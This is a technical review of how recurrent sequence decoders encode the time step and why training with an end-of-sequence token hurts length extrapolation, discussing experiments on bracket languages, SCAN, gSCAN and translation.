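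Whether training found this solution depended on the data. Networks trained on English text learned the task at all lengths up to 300 if they had enough units. Networks of the same design failed at every length above 10 when trained on tokens drawn uniformly at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that the patterns in text offer easier partial solutions on the way to an accurate count.

### Drift without a counter

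A probe can also decode the step when no part of the network counts steps. A network that continues bracket strings starts every string from the same state. A SCAN decoder starts from a summary of the command, which varies, but its first input is always the start symbol. If the state then gradually settles into a different region, its distance from the starting region indicates how many steps have passed.

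A single entry that starts at 1 and loses a tenth of its value at every step is enough to produce this effect. Nothing is added per token, but the entry is $0.9^t$ after $t$ steps, which is different at every step. Neighbouring values quickly get closer together, from 0.09 apart at steps 1 and 2 to only 0.02 apart at steps 15 and 16. If the tokens shift the entry at random by about 0.02, a probe can tell neighbouring steps apart early on but not after about step 15. A counter keeps neighbouring steps the same distance apart throughout. Probe errors that grow steadily with the step therefore suggest drift, although a leaky or noisy counter produces a similar pattern over a long enough sequence.

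The content of a sequence can also create drift. In a bracket language, the depth starts at 0 and can't exceed $t$ after $t$ brackets, so a state that encodes a depth of 4 can't belong to step 3. The depth also has the same parity as $t$. A network that tracks only the depth, as the task requires, therefore still gives a probe some information about the step. Newer recurrent models such as Mamba have their own drift, which becomes a practical problem on very long inputs.

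### Step averages and attention

When a decoder uses attention, the step number can have a definite function. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, isolated it by splitting each decoder state into three parts:

$$h_s = \mu_s + \chi_y + \delta_s$$

Here $s$ is the output step and $y$ is the token that the decoder receives at that step, normally its own previous output. The temporal component $\mu_s$ is the average state at step $s$ over a large set of sequences, excluding those that have already ended. The input component $\chi_y$ is the average difference between a state and the temporal component for its step, taken over all states where the decoder receives $y$. The remainder $\delta_s$ is the rest of the state, including any effect of earlier tokens.

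For example, suppose a decoder has two-dimensional states and the data consist of two sequences of input tokens, A then B and B then A.

| Step and token | State | $\mu_s$ | $\chi_y$ | $\delta_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A | (1, 1.2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| 1, B | (1, −1.2) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.2) |
| 2, A | (3, 0.8) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −0.2) |
| 2, B | (3, −0.8) | (3, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0.2) |

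The average of the two states at step 1 is (1, 0), and at step 2 it is (3, 0). Subtracting these averages from the two states for A gives (0, 1.2) and (0, 0.8), which average (0, 1). In this example a linear probe can read the step from the first coordinate alone, because the tokens affect only the second.

Aitken and colleagues applied the method to a one-to-one translation task, in which each input word has exactly one translation and the order stays the same. The inputs were 15 to 20 words long, with a vocabulary of three words. Their encoder and decoder were mostly GRUs, joined by a simple form of attention. The score for input position $t$ at output step $s$ is the dot product of the two states,

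$$a_{st} = h^{D}_s \cdot h^{E}_t$$

where D stands for the decoder and E for the encoder, and softmax turns the scores for all positions into weights. To translate the fifth word, the decoder should give most of its attention to input position 5. A grid of the weights, with output steps along one side and input positions along the other, then has its large values on the diagonal.

The trained network achieves this with the step averages alone. Its encoder states are approximately $\mu^E_t + \chi^E_x$, where $x$ is the input word, and its decoder states are approximately $\mu^D_s$. The word components are nearly at right angles to the step averages, so their dot products with them are close to zero. Of the nine products in the full score, only one matters:

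$$a_{st} \approx \mu^D_s \cdot \mu^E_t$$

Both sets of averages move around roughly the same circle, one step at a time. A small difference in angle can be enough to pick out one position. For example, if the circle has radius 10 and each step covers 15 degrees, the score is $100\cos(15°(s - t))$, which is 100 for the matching position, 96.6 for its neighbours and 86.6 for the positions two steps away. After softmax, the matching position gets about 94 percent of the attention and each neighbour about 3 percent.

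The word then reaches the output through the context vector, which is nearly a copy of the encoder state at position $t = s$. Its component $\chi^E_x$ points in the direction that the output layer associates with the correct translation. The decoder's state only has to supply the step. Aitken and colleagues confirmed this in a version of the network that has no recurrence and receives the position in its input. Its translations remained completely correct when they replaced every word fed to the decoder with zeros.

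Whether the step averages suffice depends on the task. If the network has to write the translation in reverse order, one of the two paths is reversed, and the attention falls on the opposite diagonal. If it has to sort the input alphabetically, the right position depends on the words, and the step averages contribute almost nothing to the scores. On an extended version of SCAN, which strings short commands together, the product of the step averages accounts for more than 77 percent of the score. The word "and" produces no action, so the actions fall behind the input, and the averages give higher scores to input positions slightly further along.

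In the recurrent network with attention, the encoder states depend far less on the step in English-to-French translation than in extended SCAN. Subtracting the step averages removes only 8 percent of the variance among the states for a given word in translation, compared with 90 percent in extended SCAN. With LSTMs instead of GRUs, the decoder relies more on what the recurrence has carried forward, since it attends to the encoder's final state in its first few steps, even in one-to-one translation.

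Without attention, the decomposition explains little, although the decoder's states still cluster by time step. The decoder has to hold the whole remaining output in its state. To translate all of the more than 14 million possible 15-word inputs in the one-to-one task, it has to start from a different state for each. But it always receives the same start symbol at the first step, so $\mu_1 + \chi_y$ is identical for every input, and everything that distinguishes the inputs is in the remainder $\delta_1$. A probe may still read the time step from the state, but the average for each step doesn't contain the information that determines the next word.

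Aitken and colleagues also asked what moves the averages from one step to the next. They ran trained networks with all inputs set to zero and compared the resulting states with the ordinary ones. In the decoder with attention, the two differed by 19 percent of the length of the state vector in one-to-one translation and by 17 percent on extended SCAN. The recurrence therefore produces most of the path without the tokens. Drift would give this result, but so could a learned counter, since it needs no tokens either. Shaping the path could also have lowered the training loss in these networks, because the attention depended on it.

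### Codes that grow and codes that repeat

The counters in the experiments of Shi and colleagues take a new value at every step, but a code for the step can also repeat in a cycle, like the minute hand of a clock. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) uses a repeating code in a proof about RWKV-7, a recurrent language model whose state consists of matrices of fixed size. The proof shows that suitable weights let a four-layer version recognise any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with some finite number $n$ of states can check. The construction processes the tokens in blocks of $n$ and tracks each token's place in its block using the position modulo $2n$, the remainder after dividing the position by $2n$.

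The first layer flips the sign of a stored number at every token, which separates odd positions from even ones. The second layer stores a direction in a plane and reflects it at every token, alternating between two mirror lines that are $\pi/n$ apart. Each pair of reflections rotates the direction by twice the angle between the mirrors, or $2\pi/n$, so the direction returns to where it started after $n$ pairs, or $2n$ tokens. With $n = 4$, it points to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7, and to 0 degrees again at step 9. The even steps use the same four directions in a different order, so steps 1 and 6 have the same direction in the second layer but opposite signs in the first.

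A code that repeats every 8 steps has taken all eight of its values by step 8, so longer sequences never produce an unfamiliar one. But the code is the same at steps 3 and 11. Over 48 steps, it explains at most 2.7 percent of the variance in the step number, whatever kind of probe is used. A classification probe for the step number modulo 8 would still be right every time. A poor score for the step number therefore doesn't rule out a repeating code, and a researcher who suspects one has to probe for the remainder.

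A growing code, by contrast, gives every step its own value, so the probe scores high, but a decoder trained on 22 steps reaches values at step 48 that never occurred in training. The copying network of Shi and colleagues still worked with such values, up to a limit. Whether another decoder does depends on how its later computations use them.

A combination of repeating codes can also run for a very long time before it repeats. Two codes with periods 8 and 9, for example, repeat together only every 72 steps. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) built networks of 23 units from linked counters of this kind, and one output of such a network repeats only after 26,966,815,349,760 steps.

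They also show that a GRU with the right weights can hold a count that restarts, at least for as long as their tests ran. The statement that a GRU cannot count should therefore be read narrowly, as meaning that it cannot hold a count that grows forever. In one of their tasks, the language model GPT-6 Astra had to write a GRU's weights directly, without training, to reproduce a network with counters that restart after up to a few hundred steps. All 40 of its GRUs stayed within the permitted error for the full test length of up to 1,048,576 steps. Some built digital counters out of gates driven to exactly 0 or 1, and others stored the count in values so small that tanh is nearly linear on them.

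Other theoretical work uses the same device. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) reuses the RWKV-7 construction, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a recurrent network with a step counter that resets to 1 after a fixed number of steps. In all these cases, people or a language model chose the weights, so none of them shows that ordinary training on a decoding task would produce a repeating code.

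The circular path that Aitken and colleagues found is a learned code that could either keep growing or repeat past the training length. Within the training length, every step has its own place on the circle, so the code works like a growing one. In the example with 15 degrees per step, a path that kept going round would put step 25 in the same place as step 1, and the decoder would then divide its attention between the two input positions.

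## Training with and without an end-of-sequence token

A decoder trained on complete outputs has to predict EOS at the end of each one, and tracking the step number can help it do that. To test what happens without this incentive, Newman and colleagues trained the same networks with EOS at the end of every training output (+EOS) and without it (−EOS), then compared them on sequences longer than any in training. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on what causes length tracking. The −EOS networks did much better on brackets and SCAN, but it is harder to establish that length tracking was the reason.

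### The two conditions and the length oracle

The idea that decoders count towards EOS came from observing their behaviour. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) trained GRU-based networks to apply up to four lookup tables in a row and tested them on five to nine. On the simplest version of the task, the output of the network with their new attention mechanism was correct until it stopped, but it often stopped too soon. They inferred that the decoder has an internal counter that makes EOS more likely at steps beyond those in training, but they did not look for this counter in the hidden states.

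The way a decoder scores its tokens shows why EOS could affect the state. Each token $v$ has a fixed vector $w_v$, and its score at step $t$ is the dot product $w_v \cdot h_t$. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, defines the EOS margin as the lead of EOS over the best ordinary token:

$$m_t = w_{\text{EOS}} \cdot h_t - \max_{v \neq \text{EOS}} w_v \cdot h_t$$

The decoder writes ordinary tokens while the margin is zero or negative and stops once it is positive. Unlike training without EOS, training with EOS therefore requires states that keep the margin negative until the last token and then make it positive.

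A −EOS network never stops by itself, so Newman and colleagues compared the two versions under a length oracle. They blocked EOS, let both networks generate past the length of the longest correct output, and then cut each output at the best place. On SCAN that is the correct length, as in the earlier test by Lake and Baroni. If a +EOS network does worse than a −EOS network in this comparison, the difference must come from training with EOS.

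Dubois and colleagues used a more lenient score, which checks only the tokens the decoder writes before EOS, so a decoder that writes one correct token and stops gets full marks. Under the oracle, the decoder has to produce the whole output.

### Bracket strings ten times longer

The first experiment used Dyck-(2,m), the language with two types of bracket and at most $m$ open at once, for $m$ = 4, 6 and 8. The networks were single-layer LSTMs with $5m$ units. Newman and colleagues generated the strings at random, opening or closing a bracket with equal probability wherever both were allowed. They set a minimum length of $6m(m-2)+40$ so that the depth would rise from 0 to $m$ and return at least three times on average. This kept a network from succeeding by remembering only the first few brackets. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings.

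The main score measures memory for open brackets. Wherever a bracket may close, the network passes if it gives the correct closing bracket more than 80 percent of the total probability it gives to closing brackets. For example, if the two closing brackets together get a probability of 0.2, the correct one needs more than 0.16. Newman and colleagues calculated the pass rate separately for each distance between an opening bracket and its partner, then averaged over distances so that the many close pairs wouldn't dominate the score.

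All the networks closed brackets perfectly on new strings whose lengths were within the training range. The table shows results on the longer strings, as medians of five training runs, with one row added for comparison.

| | m = 4 | m = 6 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lengths | 88–116 | 184–228 | 328–396 |
| Test lengths | 950–1,050 | 1,840–2,280 | 3,280–3,960 |
| Closing score, +EOS | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
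| Closing score, −EOS | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Perplexity, +EOS | 7.09 | 5.14 | 5.24 |
| Perplexity, −EOS | 2.93 | 2.60 | 2.68 |
| End-probe accuracy, +EOS | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| End-probe accuracy, −EOS | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always answering "cannot end" | 0.875 | 0.917 | 0.938 |

In this test the networks read correct strings and predict each next bracket, so their own mistakes never enter the input. Accumulated errors therefore cannot explain why the +EOS networks fail.

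Perplexity measures how uncertain a network is about the next token, and a uniform guess among four brackets has a perplexity of 4. The random process that generated the strings sets a lower limit. At depths between 0 and $m$, it closes the last bracket half of the time and otherwise opens one of two types, which amounts to 1.5 bits of uncertainty. At depth 0 it must open a bracket of either type, which is 1 bit, and at depth $m$ it must close the last one, which is 0 bits. A long string spends a share of $1/m$ of its steps at each intermediate depth and half that share at each of the two extremes. The average uncertainty per token is then

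$$\frac{1.5\,(m-1) + 0.5}{m}\ \text{bits}$$

For $m = 4$ this is 1.25 bits, or a perplexity of $2^{1.25} = 2.38$. Within the training range, the +EOS network had a perplexity of 2.39 and the −EOS network 2.38, so both had learned the language almost perfectly. On the long strings, the −EOS network stayed fairly close to the limit, while the +EOS network did worse than a uniform guess. The +EOS network's perplexity may have risen partly because it wrongly gave probability to EOS. This doesn't affect the closing score, which compares only the closing brackets with each other.

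The −EOS networks also fell short of a perfect score, and Newman and colleagues suspected another cue to length. Every training string ended with all its brackets closed, so closing brackets became more common towards the end, and the step number still helped to predict them. When the researchers removed a random number of tokens from the end of each training string and trained the −EOS networks again, the median closing score rose to 1.0 at all three depths.

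This result supports the idea that a network extrapolates worse when tracking length helps it fit the training data. It also suggests that the presence of EOS may matter less than when it occurs. With $m = 4$, no training string ends before its 88th token, although the brackets balance many times before that. To predict EOS well, a network has to distinguish early balanced points from late ones. Without the minimum length, a balanced string would end with probability one half at any step, so the step number would not help predict EOS. A +EOS network trained on such strings might extrapolate well, but Newman and colleagues did not test this.

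In a related experiment, LSTMs extrapolated well on a task that did not reward tracking length. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, trained LSTMs on strings of 2 to 50 brackets with a depth of at most 10. At each step the network had to predict which characters could come next, which depends only on the brackets still open. With two bracket types, the LSTMs were right at every step on 99.6 percent of strings with 52 to 100 brackets and 96.0 percent of those with 102 to 150. The experiment did not compare training with and without EOS, and the longest test strings were only three times the maximum training length.

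### Length manifolds

Newman and colleagues looked for a difference inside the networks by plotting the hidden states for $m = 4$ along their first two principal components. The states formed clusters according to which brackets were open and in what order. In both versions of the network, the hidden state jumped from cluster to cluster as brackets opened and closed.

In the +EOS network, the clusters were stretched out, with states from early in a string at one side and states with the same open brackets from late in the string at the other. Newman and colleagues call these clusters length manifolds. They relate the manifolds to the counters that LSTMs can build, and suggest that the manifolds form because the network has to predict where strings end.

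On longer strings, the states of the +EOS network moved past the ends of the manifolds. Many piled up at the tips, and others left the region that the training states had occupied. Newman and colleagues hypothesise that the network's update rule breaks down near the ends of the manifolds, so a new bracket no longer moves the state to the right cluster. The −EOS plot shows no manifolds within the training range. Some appear on the longer strings, but with less disruption than in the +EOS network.

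The cluster for balanced strings was separate from the others, which offered a way to decide when a −EOS network should stop. Newman and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden state whether the string could end at that point. The probe was 100 percent accurate within the training range for both versions of the network. On longer strings, it was more accurate for the −EOS networks, as the table shows.

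These accuracies look better than they are, because a string is balanced at only about $1/(2m)$ of its positions. If the accuracy counts all positions equally, a probe that always answers "cannot end" is right 87.5 percent of the time for $m = 4$. The +EOS probe reached 90 percent, so it made only a fifth fewer errors than this constant answer. For $m = 8$ it made about half as many. The −EOS probe made almost no errors at the two greater depths, but at $m = 4$ it was also only slightly better than the constant answer.

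### SCAN and the length attractor

For SCAN, Newman and colleagues used the two-layer LSTM without attention that had done best on Lake and Baroni's random split. The table below shows the proportion of commands with a completely correct output, again as the median of five runs. The columns give the length of the longest output in the training data.

| Network and evaluation | 22 | 24 | 28 | 33 | 40 |
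|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +EOS, stopping by itself | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| +EOS with oracle | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| −EOS with oracle | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the usual 22-action split, the oracle barely helped the +EOS network, so nearly all of that network's failures included wrong content. The −EOS network got more than three times as many commands right, a gap of 43 percentage points. It also led at all ten other cut-offs, but by 5 to 25 points, with a median of about 11.5. The 22-action split is also the one that lacks all examples of "around left thrice" and "around right thrice", so its gap reflects new command patterns as well as length.

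For example, the command "look around left thrice" requires LTURN LOOK twelve times, or 24 actions. Under the oracle, the +EOS network trained on the 22-action split wrote the pair correctly eight times, then continued with LOOK JUMP LOOK JUMP LOOK JUMP LOOK LOOK, even though the command does not involve jumping. The −EOS network wrote all 24 actions correctly.

PCA plots of the decoder states suggest why the +EOS network produces repeated or irrelevant actions. Once the network gives EOS the highest probability, its states enter a small region, which Newman and colleagues call a length attractor, and stay there even when the experimenter makes the network continue. A state that hardly moves could not keep track of which action is due. The −EOS states at the same points of the same outputs keep moving between the clusters for different actions. Training does not discourage the attractor in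 a +EOS network, because nothing follows EOS in the training data and the loss therefore never penalises what the network would do next.

To plot the paths of individual commands, Newman and colleagues fed the networks the correct actions instead of their own output. The +EOS states still reached the attractor, so accumulated wrong inputs cannot be the cause here either.

The step at which the attractor takes effect also varies. In one plotted example that requires 48 actions, the state reaches it only at position 33, well past the training length of 22. Newman and colleagues take this as a sign that the +EOS network has some ability to extrapolate, which the attractor suppresses. In "look around left thrice", by contrast, the errors start at the 17th action, still within the training length. The first 16 actions are the complete output for "look around left twice", which was in the training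 data, so the network may have treated the command as finished there. A code for whether the output is complete fits these examples better than a simple count that fails after 22.

### German-to-English translation

The advantage of −EOS training almost disappeared on real language. Newman and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs with attention on German-English sentence pairs from the European Parliament, with cut-offs of 10, 15 and 25 English tokens. They removed the final punctuation from every sentence because a full stop would have revealed the end even without EOS. The oracle tried all lengths within seven tokens of the reference translation's and kept the one with the best BLEU, which scores overlap with the reference from 0 to 100.

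| Longest training sentence | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +EOS with oracle, longer sentences | 4.64 | 11.75 | 20.34 |
| −EOS with oracle, longer sentences | 5.14 | 12.53 | 20.12 |

The −EOS networks scored 0.5 and 0.78 points higher than the +EOS networks at the two shorter cut-offs and 0.22 points lower at the longest. On sentences within the training range, the two versions differed by up to 0.59 points, so gaps of this size are weak evidence about the effect of length. Choosing the stopping point mattered more. At the cut-off of 10, the oracle alone raised the +EOS score from 1.75 to 4.64.

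Newman and colleagues speculate that ordinary text has many subtler signs of how much of a sentence is left, and that the networks trained with and without the token both learned to track length from these signs. That would fit their account of SCAN and the bracket languages, but they did not measure length tracking in the translation networks.

### From EOS to length tracking to failure

*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* concludes that learning to predict EOS makes networks track output length in a way that fails beyond the training range. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, summarises this finding by saying that EOS introduces an "implicit counter". The quality of the evidence varies widely across the argument's three steps.

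Comparing the two versions directly tests whether training with EOS harms content on longer sequences, because the network design and the task stay the same. The −EOS version did better in all three bracket languages and at all eleven SCAN cut-offs, so the harm is well established for these LSTMs and these data.

The claim that EOS causes length tracking rests on PCA plots. The two plotted directions cover 62 to 68 percent of the variance for the bracket networks and 28 to 30 percent for SCAN, so the state may still encode the step number even if the plot shows no manifolds. Suppose one entry of the state rises by 0.01 per step over 48 steps, while several others switch independently between −1 and 1 according to which brackets are open. The rising entry has a variance of about 0.02, and each switching entry has a variance of 1. The first two principal components would consist only of switching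 entries, so the plot would not show the step number, even though a linear probe could read it exactly.

Newman and colleagues did not train a probe for the step number, but they expect the length tracking of their −EOS networks to be linearly decodable. They also propose training +EOS networks with an extra objective that discourages predicting position. If a probe recovered the step number equally well from both kinds of network, encoding the step number could not by itself explain why only one kind fails. The explanation would have to be how the networks encode it or how they use it.

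The evidence is weakest for the last link, that tracking position causes the failure. On SCAN, colouring the states by position shows that both versions track position to some extent, which Newman and colleagues consider necessary for the task. One version still extrapolates much better, so tracking position is not enough to cause the failure. The visible difference on SCAN is the attractor, and a network could have an attractor for finished outputs without keeping a general count of steps. Newman and colleagues also did not alter the position information in a trained network to see whether its output would change.

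Lake and Baroni's GRU was trained with EOS, yet under the oracle it scored 60.2 percent on the 22-action split, almost the same as the −EOS LSTM's 61 percent. Newman and colleagues suggest that the GRU may have avoided the attractor because GRUs are worse at counting than LSTMs. But this GRU also had attention and only 50 units, compared with 200 in each layer of the LSTM, so any of these differences could be responsible.

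### Later evidence

None of the later studies described here retrains these LSTMs with and without EOS, but several show that networks can learn EOS and still extrapolate. In *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) trained GRU-based networks to copy strings of 5 to 10 digits, followed by EOS. With attention based only on content, the networks copied no 15-digit string correctly. When the attention also used the distance between the input position and the output step, they copied every 100-digit string and stopped in the right place without an oracle. The attention mechanism receives the step number from outside, so the recurrent state does not have to supply it. On SCAN's 22-action split, which is harder to solve by position alone, their best network averaged 29.5 percent.

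*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) repeated the SCAN cut-offs, but only with Transformers, which have no recurrent state. All the networks were trained with EOS and had to end their outputs themselves. With absolute position numbers, none scored above 36 percent at any cut-off. With relative positions and the same weights in every layer, the networks scored 100 percent at every cut-off from 26 upwards. Csordás and colleagues conclude that absolute positions are the main cause of the EOS problem in Transformers.

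Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, tested another change to EOS, also only in Transformers. They used a different EOS token for each sentence length. In a very wide search for the most probable German-to-English translation, this cut the share of empty outputs from 52.5 to 2.5 percent. The method offers little help beyond the training length, because the EOS tokens for longer sentences never occur as correct answers in training.

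Dräger's experiments come closest to the causal test that Newman and colleagues did not run. Dräger trained simple recurrent networks with a tanh update to write an eight-token string two, three or four times and then EOS. After the network has read the string and the number of copies, it receives no further input, not even its own output, so its state alone must determine when it stops.

These networks encode the number of tokens remaining instead of the number already written. For example, a network that has finished two of four copies is in nearly the same state as one that is about to write the first of two. The average distance between matching states was 16.5 percent of the distance between states one copy apart. To show that the network uses this code, Dräger took the state at the boundary between two copies and applied a transformation, fitted on other strings, that moves it to the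 region for one fewer remaining copy. The network then wrote the correct shortened output, with EOS one copy earlier, in 94.4 percent of cases. When Dräger fitted the transformation to mismatched strings, no output was completely correct.

Dräger also tested linear state space models, which are recurrent networks that update their state by matrix multiplication without a nonlinearity. Adding a multiple of one fixed direction to the state at the start of a three-copy output changed the number of copies to one, two, four or five. Across these four targets, the five trained models wrote 91.1 to 97.4 percent of the outputs completely correctly. Five copies take 40 tokens, while the longest training output had 32. If each target had the same number of test strings, every model got at least 64 percent of the five-copy outputs right. A recurrent network trained with EOS can therefore use its length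 code correctly beyond the training length, at least when a researcher sets the code. Dräger trained no networks without EOS, so the experiment does not show whether they would develop a similar code.

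## The gSCAN experiment: a decoder that tracks the step and one that does not

Newman and colleagues inferred length tracking from plots, without fitting a probe for the step number. Setzler and colleagues fitted such a probe on gSCAN, where they compared two ways of running the same LSTM decoder. The standard version fails on almost every output longer than the 15-action training limit, and a probe predicts the step number from its states correctly nearly every time. Recursive Decoding, the other version, gets most of these long outputs right, but a probe predicts the step poorly from its states. Setzler and colleagues argue that the standard decoder fails because its states encode the step. But the two versions also receive different inputs, which alone could explain both results.

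### Predicting one action, then updating the grid

The baseline is the decoder of Ruis and colleagues, a single LSTM layer with 100 units. One encoder turns the command into a vector for each word, and another turns the starting grid into a vector for each cell. These vectors stay the same while the decoder generates actions. At each step, the decoder uses its previous state to compute attention over the words, then uses that state and the resulting context vector to compute attention over the cells. The two context vectors and the previous action update the state, and together with the new state, they determine the score of each possible next action.

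This design forces the decoder to keep track of its progress. Suppose the agent faces east and the target is eleven columns away in the same row. The correct output is eleven walks and then EOS. After the first walk, the previous action is always "walk", and the encodings of the command and the grid never change. If the decoder's state repeated as well, it would output "walk" forever. The state therefore has to change with each step in a way that lets the decoder stop at the right time, for example by counting the moves made or remaining.

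Recursive Decoding shows the decoder the current grid instead. In the earlier example, "walk to the small red circle", where the correct answer is walk, walk, turn right, walk, it works as follows:

1. The encoders process the command and the starting grid, and the decoder outputs "walk".
2. The program moves the agent one column east and encodes the new grid. The decoder receives this encoding along with its previous action and state, and outputs "walk" again.
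3. The updated grid shows the agent directly north of the circle, still facing east. The decoder outputs "turn right".
4. The agent now faces south, towards the circle, and the decoder outputs "walk".
5. The agent is on the circle, and the decoder outputs EOS.

During training, the correct actions update the grid, so the decoder learns from every intermediate grid along the correct path. In use, the grid is updated by the actions the decoder predicts.

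The method turns a long task into progressively shorter ones. If the target is eleven columns east and nine rows south, the correct output has 21 actions: eleven walks, a right turn and nine more walks. After the first six walks, the grid shows a task that needs 15 more actions, which is within the training range. For an output of $T$ actions, only the first $T - 15$ predictions start from a grid that needs more actions than any in training. That is one prediction for 16 actions and 32 for 47. Even for these predictions, the decoder only has to choose the next action, and "walk" is correct as long as the target's column lies ahead.

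The LSTM state still carries over from step to step, and some commands require this memory. In gSCAN, a heavy object moves one cell for every two pushes. The first push of each pair leaves the grid unchanged, and the previous action is "push" after both the first push and the second, so the decoder has to remember whether it is halfway through a pair. Two alternating values are enough to track this, and they carry almost no information about the total number of steps.

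*MetaText* (Howland, Yaros and Kono, 2022), a technical report co-written by one of the inventors of Recursive Decoding, describes the method as moving all state tracking into the grid. This is true of the agent's position and heading, but the heavy objects make the description slightly too strong.

### Accuracy beyond the training length

On test outputs of 16 to 47 actions, the baseline had an exact match of 2.10 percent and Recursive Decoding had 84.42 percent. The table also includes a version in which the agent starts with a random heading, whereas in the original data it always faces east. In the novel-direction test, the target is south-west of the agent, a direction that never occurs in training.

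| Exact match, percent | Baseline | Recursive Decoding | Recursive Decoding, random headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer outputs | 2.1 | 84.4 | 79.3 |
| Novel direction | 0.0 | 3.1 | 43.6 |

Updating the grid was enough to solve most of the length test, but the novel-direction test also required varied headings. Howland and colleagues add that the decoder with random headings reached the right cell in 86.3 percent of novel-direction cases if routes that differ from the reference answer count as correct.

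The remaining errors of Recursive Decoding on long outputs could come from a small error rate that is the same at every step. A decoder that is right 99.2 percent of the time at each step would get about 85 percent of 20-action outputs completely right, without becoming less accurate after step 15. A constant error rate can't explain the baseline, whose accuracy collapses within two actions of the training limit.

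To see what the baseline gets wrong, Setzler and colleagues also compared the structure of its outputs with that of the correct answers, ignoring how many times each action is repeated. The structure was right in 72 percent of outputs and the direction in 80 percent, but the outputs usually contained too few actions. In the 21-action example, eight walks, a right turn and six walks would have the right structure and direction but leave the agent short of the target. Since only 2.1 percent of outputs were completely correct, about 70 percent had the right structure and the wrong number of repetitions.

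The baseline therefore usually produces the right kind of route but gets the distance wrong. An early EOS or an early turn can cause this error. In the example, the agent turns three columns too soon, so a length oracle that blocked EOS would not correct its path. The template analysis does not show how often each cause occurred.

### Reading the step from both decoders

Setzler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the 100-dimensional hidden states of both decoders. They recorded these states on the length test, plotted them along their first two principal components, and coloured them by time step. The baseline's late states gathered in a small region apart from the early ones, while with Recursive Decoding the late states overlapped the early ones.

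They then trained the two-layer probe described earlier on each decoder's states. On held-out states, the probe predicted the time step to within 1 step for 99.54 percent of the baseline's states and 22.43 percent of Recursive Decoding's.

Setzler and colleagues combine these findings into an explanation of why one decoder extrapolates and the other does not:

- The baseline's states explicitly encode the time step.
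- Steps past 15 never occur in training, so the states at those steps lie in an unfamiliar region.
- The decoder has not learned to choose actions correctly from states in that region.
- With Recursive Decoding, the states do not encode the step, so late states resemble early ones and the decoder continues to work.

They relate the region of late states to the length attractors that Newman and colleagues found on SCAN.

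The baseline decoder's design could plausibly explain the harm. The decoder's state helps to compute the attention over the command, the attention over the grid and the scores of the actions. An unfamiliar state could therefore direct attention to the wrong words or cells, and also distort the choice of action directly. But Setzler and colleagues report no experiment that changes the encoded step and measures the effect on the output, so their causal claim depends on the comparison between the two decoders.

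### What the two scores mean

The baseline's score of 99.54 percent is far above chance. Setzler and colleagues give no chance level, but the lengths of the test outputs put an upper bound on it. Every correct output has at least 16 actions, so if the states cover whole outputs, the best constant guess is within 1 step for at most 3/16 of the states, or 18.75 percent. A count of the moves remaining would not allow such a high score either, since the outputs vary in length. The state must contain the elapsed step or something equivalent, such as the total length together with the number of moves left.

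Setzler and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the states from one output on the same side of the split. Putting them on both sides could have raised the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the decoders if the states were split the same way for both.

Whether the probe is linear matters more. Setzler and colleagues call it an MLP but mention no nonlinearity between its two layers, and without one it is linear. That would make the baseline result more informative, because it would mean that the step can be read along one direction, but it would make the Recursive Decoding result less informative, because a linear probe can miss a curved or repeating code.

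The score of 22.43 percent is also hard to interpret, because the chance level depends on whether Setzler and colleagues rounded the predictions before scoring them. If they did, the score is only 3.7 percentage points above the limit for a constant guess, which suggests that the probe found very little. Without rounding, the chance level is usually lower, because a probe trained on squared error that finds nothing predicts the mean step, which is usually not a whole number. A prediction of 8.5, for example, is within 1 of only two steps, 8 and 9, which make up at most 12.5 percent of states. The score is almost twice that.

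Even with this score, the states could contain a good deal of rough information about the step. If the probe's errors are normally distributed and the probe does not round its predictions, 22.43 percent corresponds to a typical error of about 3.5 steps, which would give an R-squared of 0.63 on outputs of 20 actions. With rounding, the typical error would be about 5.3 steps and the R-squared only 0.17. The result shows that the probe cannot read the exact step, but not that the states contain no information about it.

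We would expect the states to carry some rough information about the step even if the decoder did not count. The grid changes as the agent approaches its target, and the states probably reflect this. A state that shows the agent next to its target is more likely to come late in the output than early. The contrast between the two decoders is therefore best seen as one between a precise record of the step and, at most, a vague one.

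### Whether a stuck state can reveal the step

The comparison with length attractors has a problem. On SCAN, Newman and colleagues saw states enter the region for EOS and stay there, but a probe can't recover the number of steps from a state that has stopped changing. If all the baseline's states after step 15 were the same, the probe would predict the same step for all of them. That prediction would be within 1 of the correct step at most three times, so on an output of 25 actions the probe would be off by more than 1 on at least seven of the last ten steps.

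The reported score leaves little room for such errors. A success rate of 99.54 percent means one miss in about 217 states. If the held-out states cover complete outputs of 16 actions or more, at least 1/16 of them come from after step 15. Even if every miss fell on those late states, the probe would still be right for at least

$$1 - \frac{0.0046}{1/16} = 92.6\ \text{percent}$$

of them. Unless nearly all the outputs had only a few actions more than 15, the late states must then have kept moving in an orderly way.

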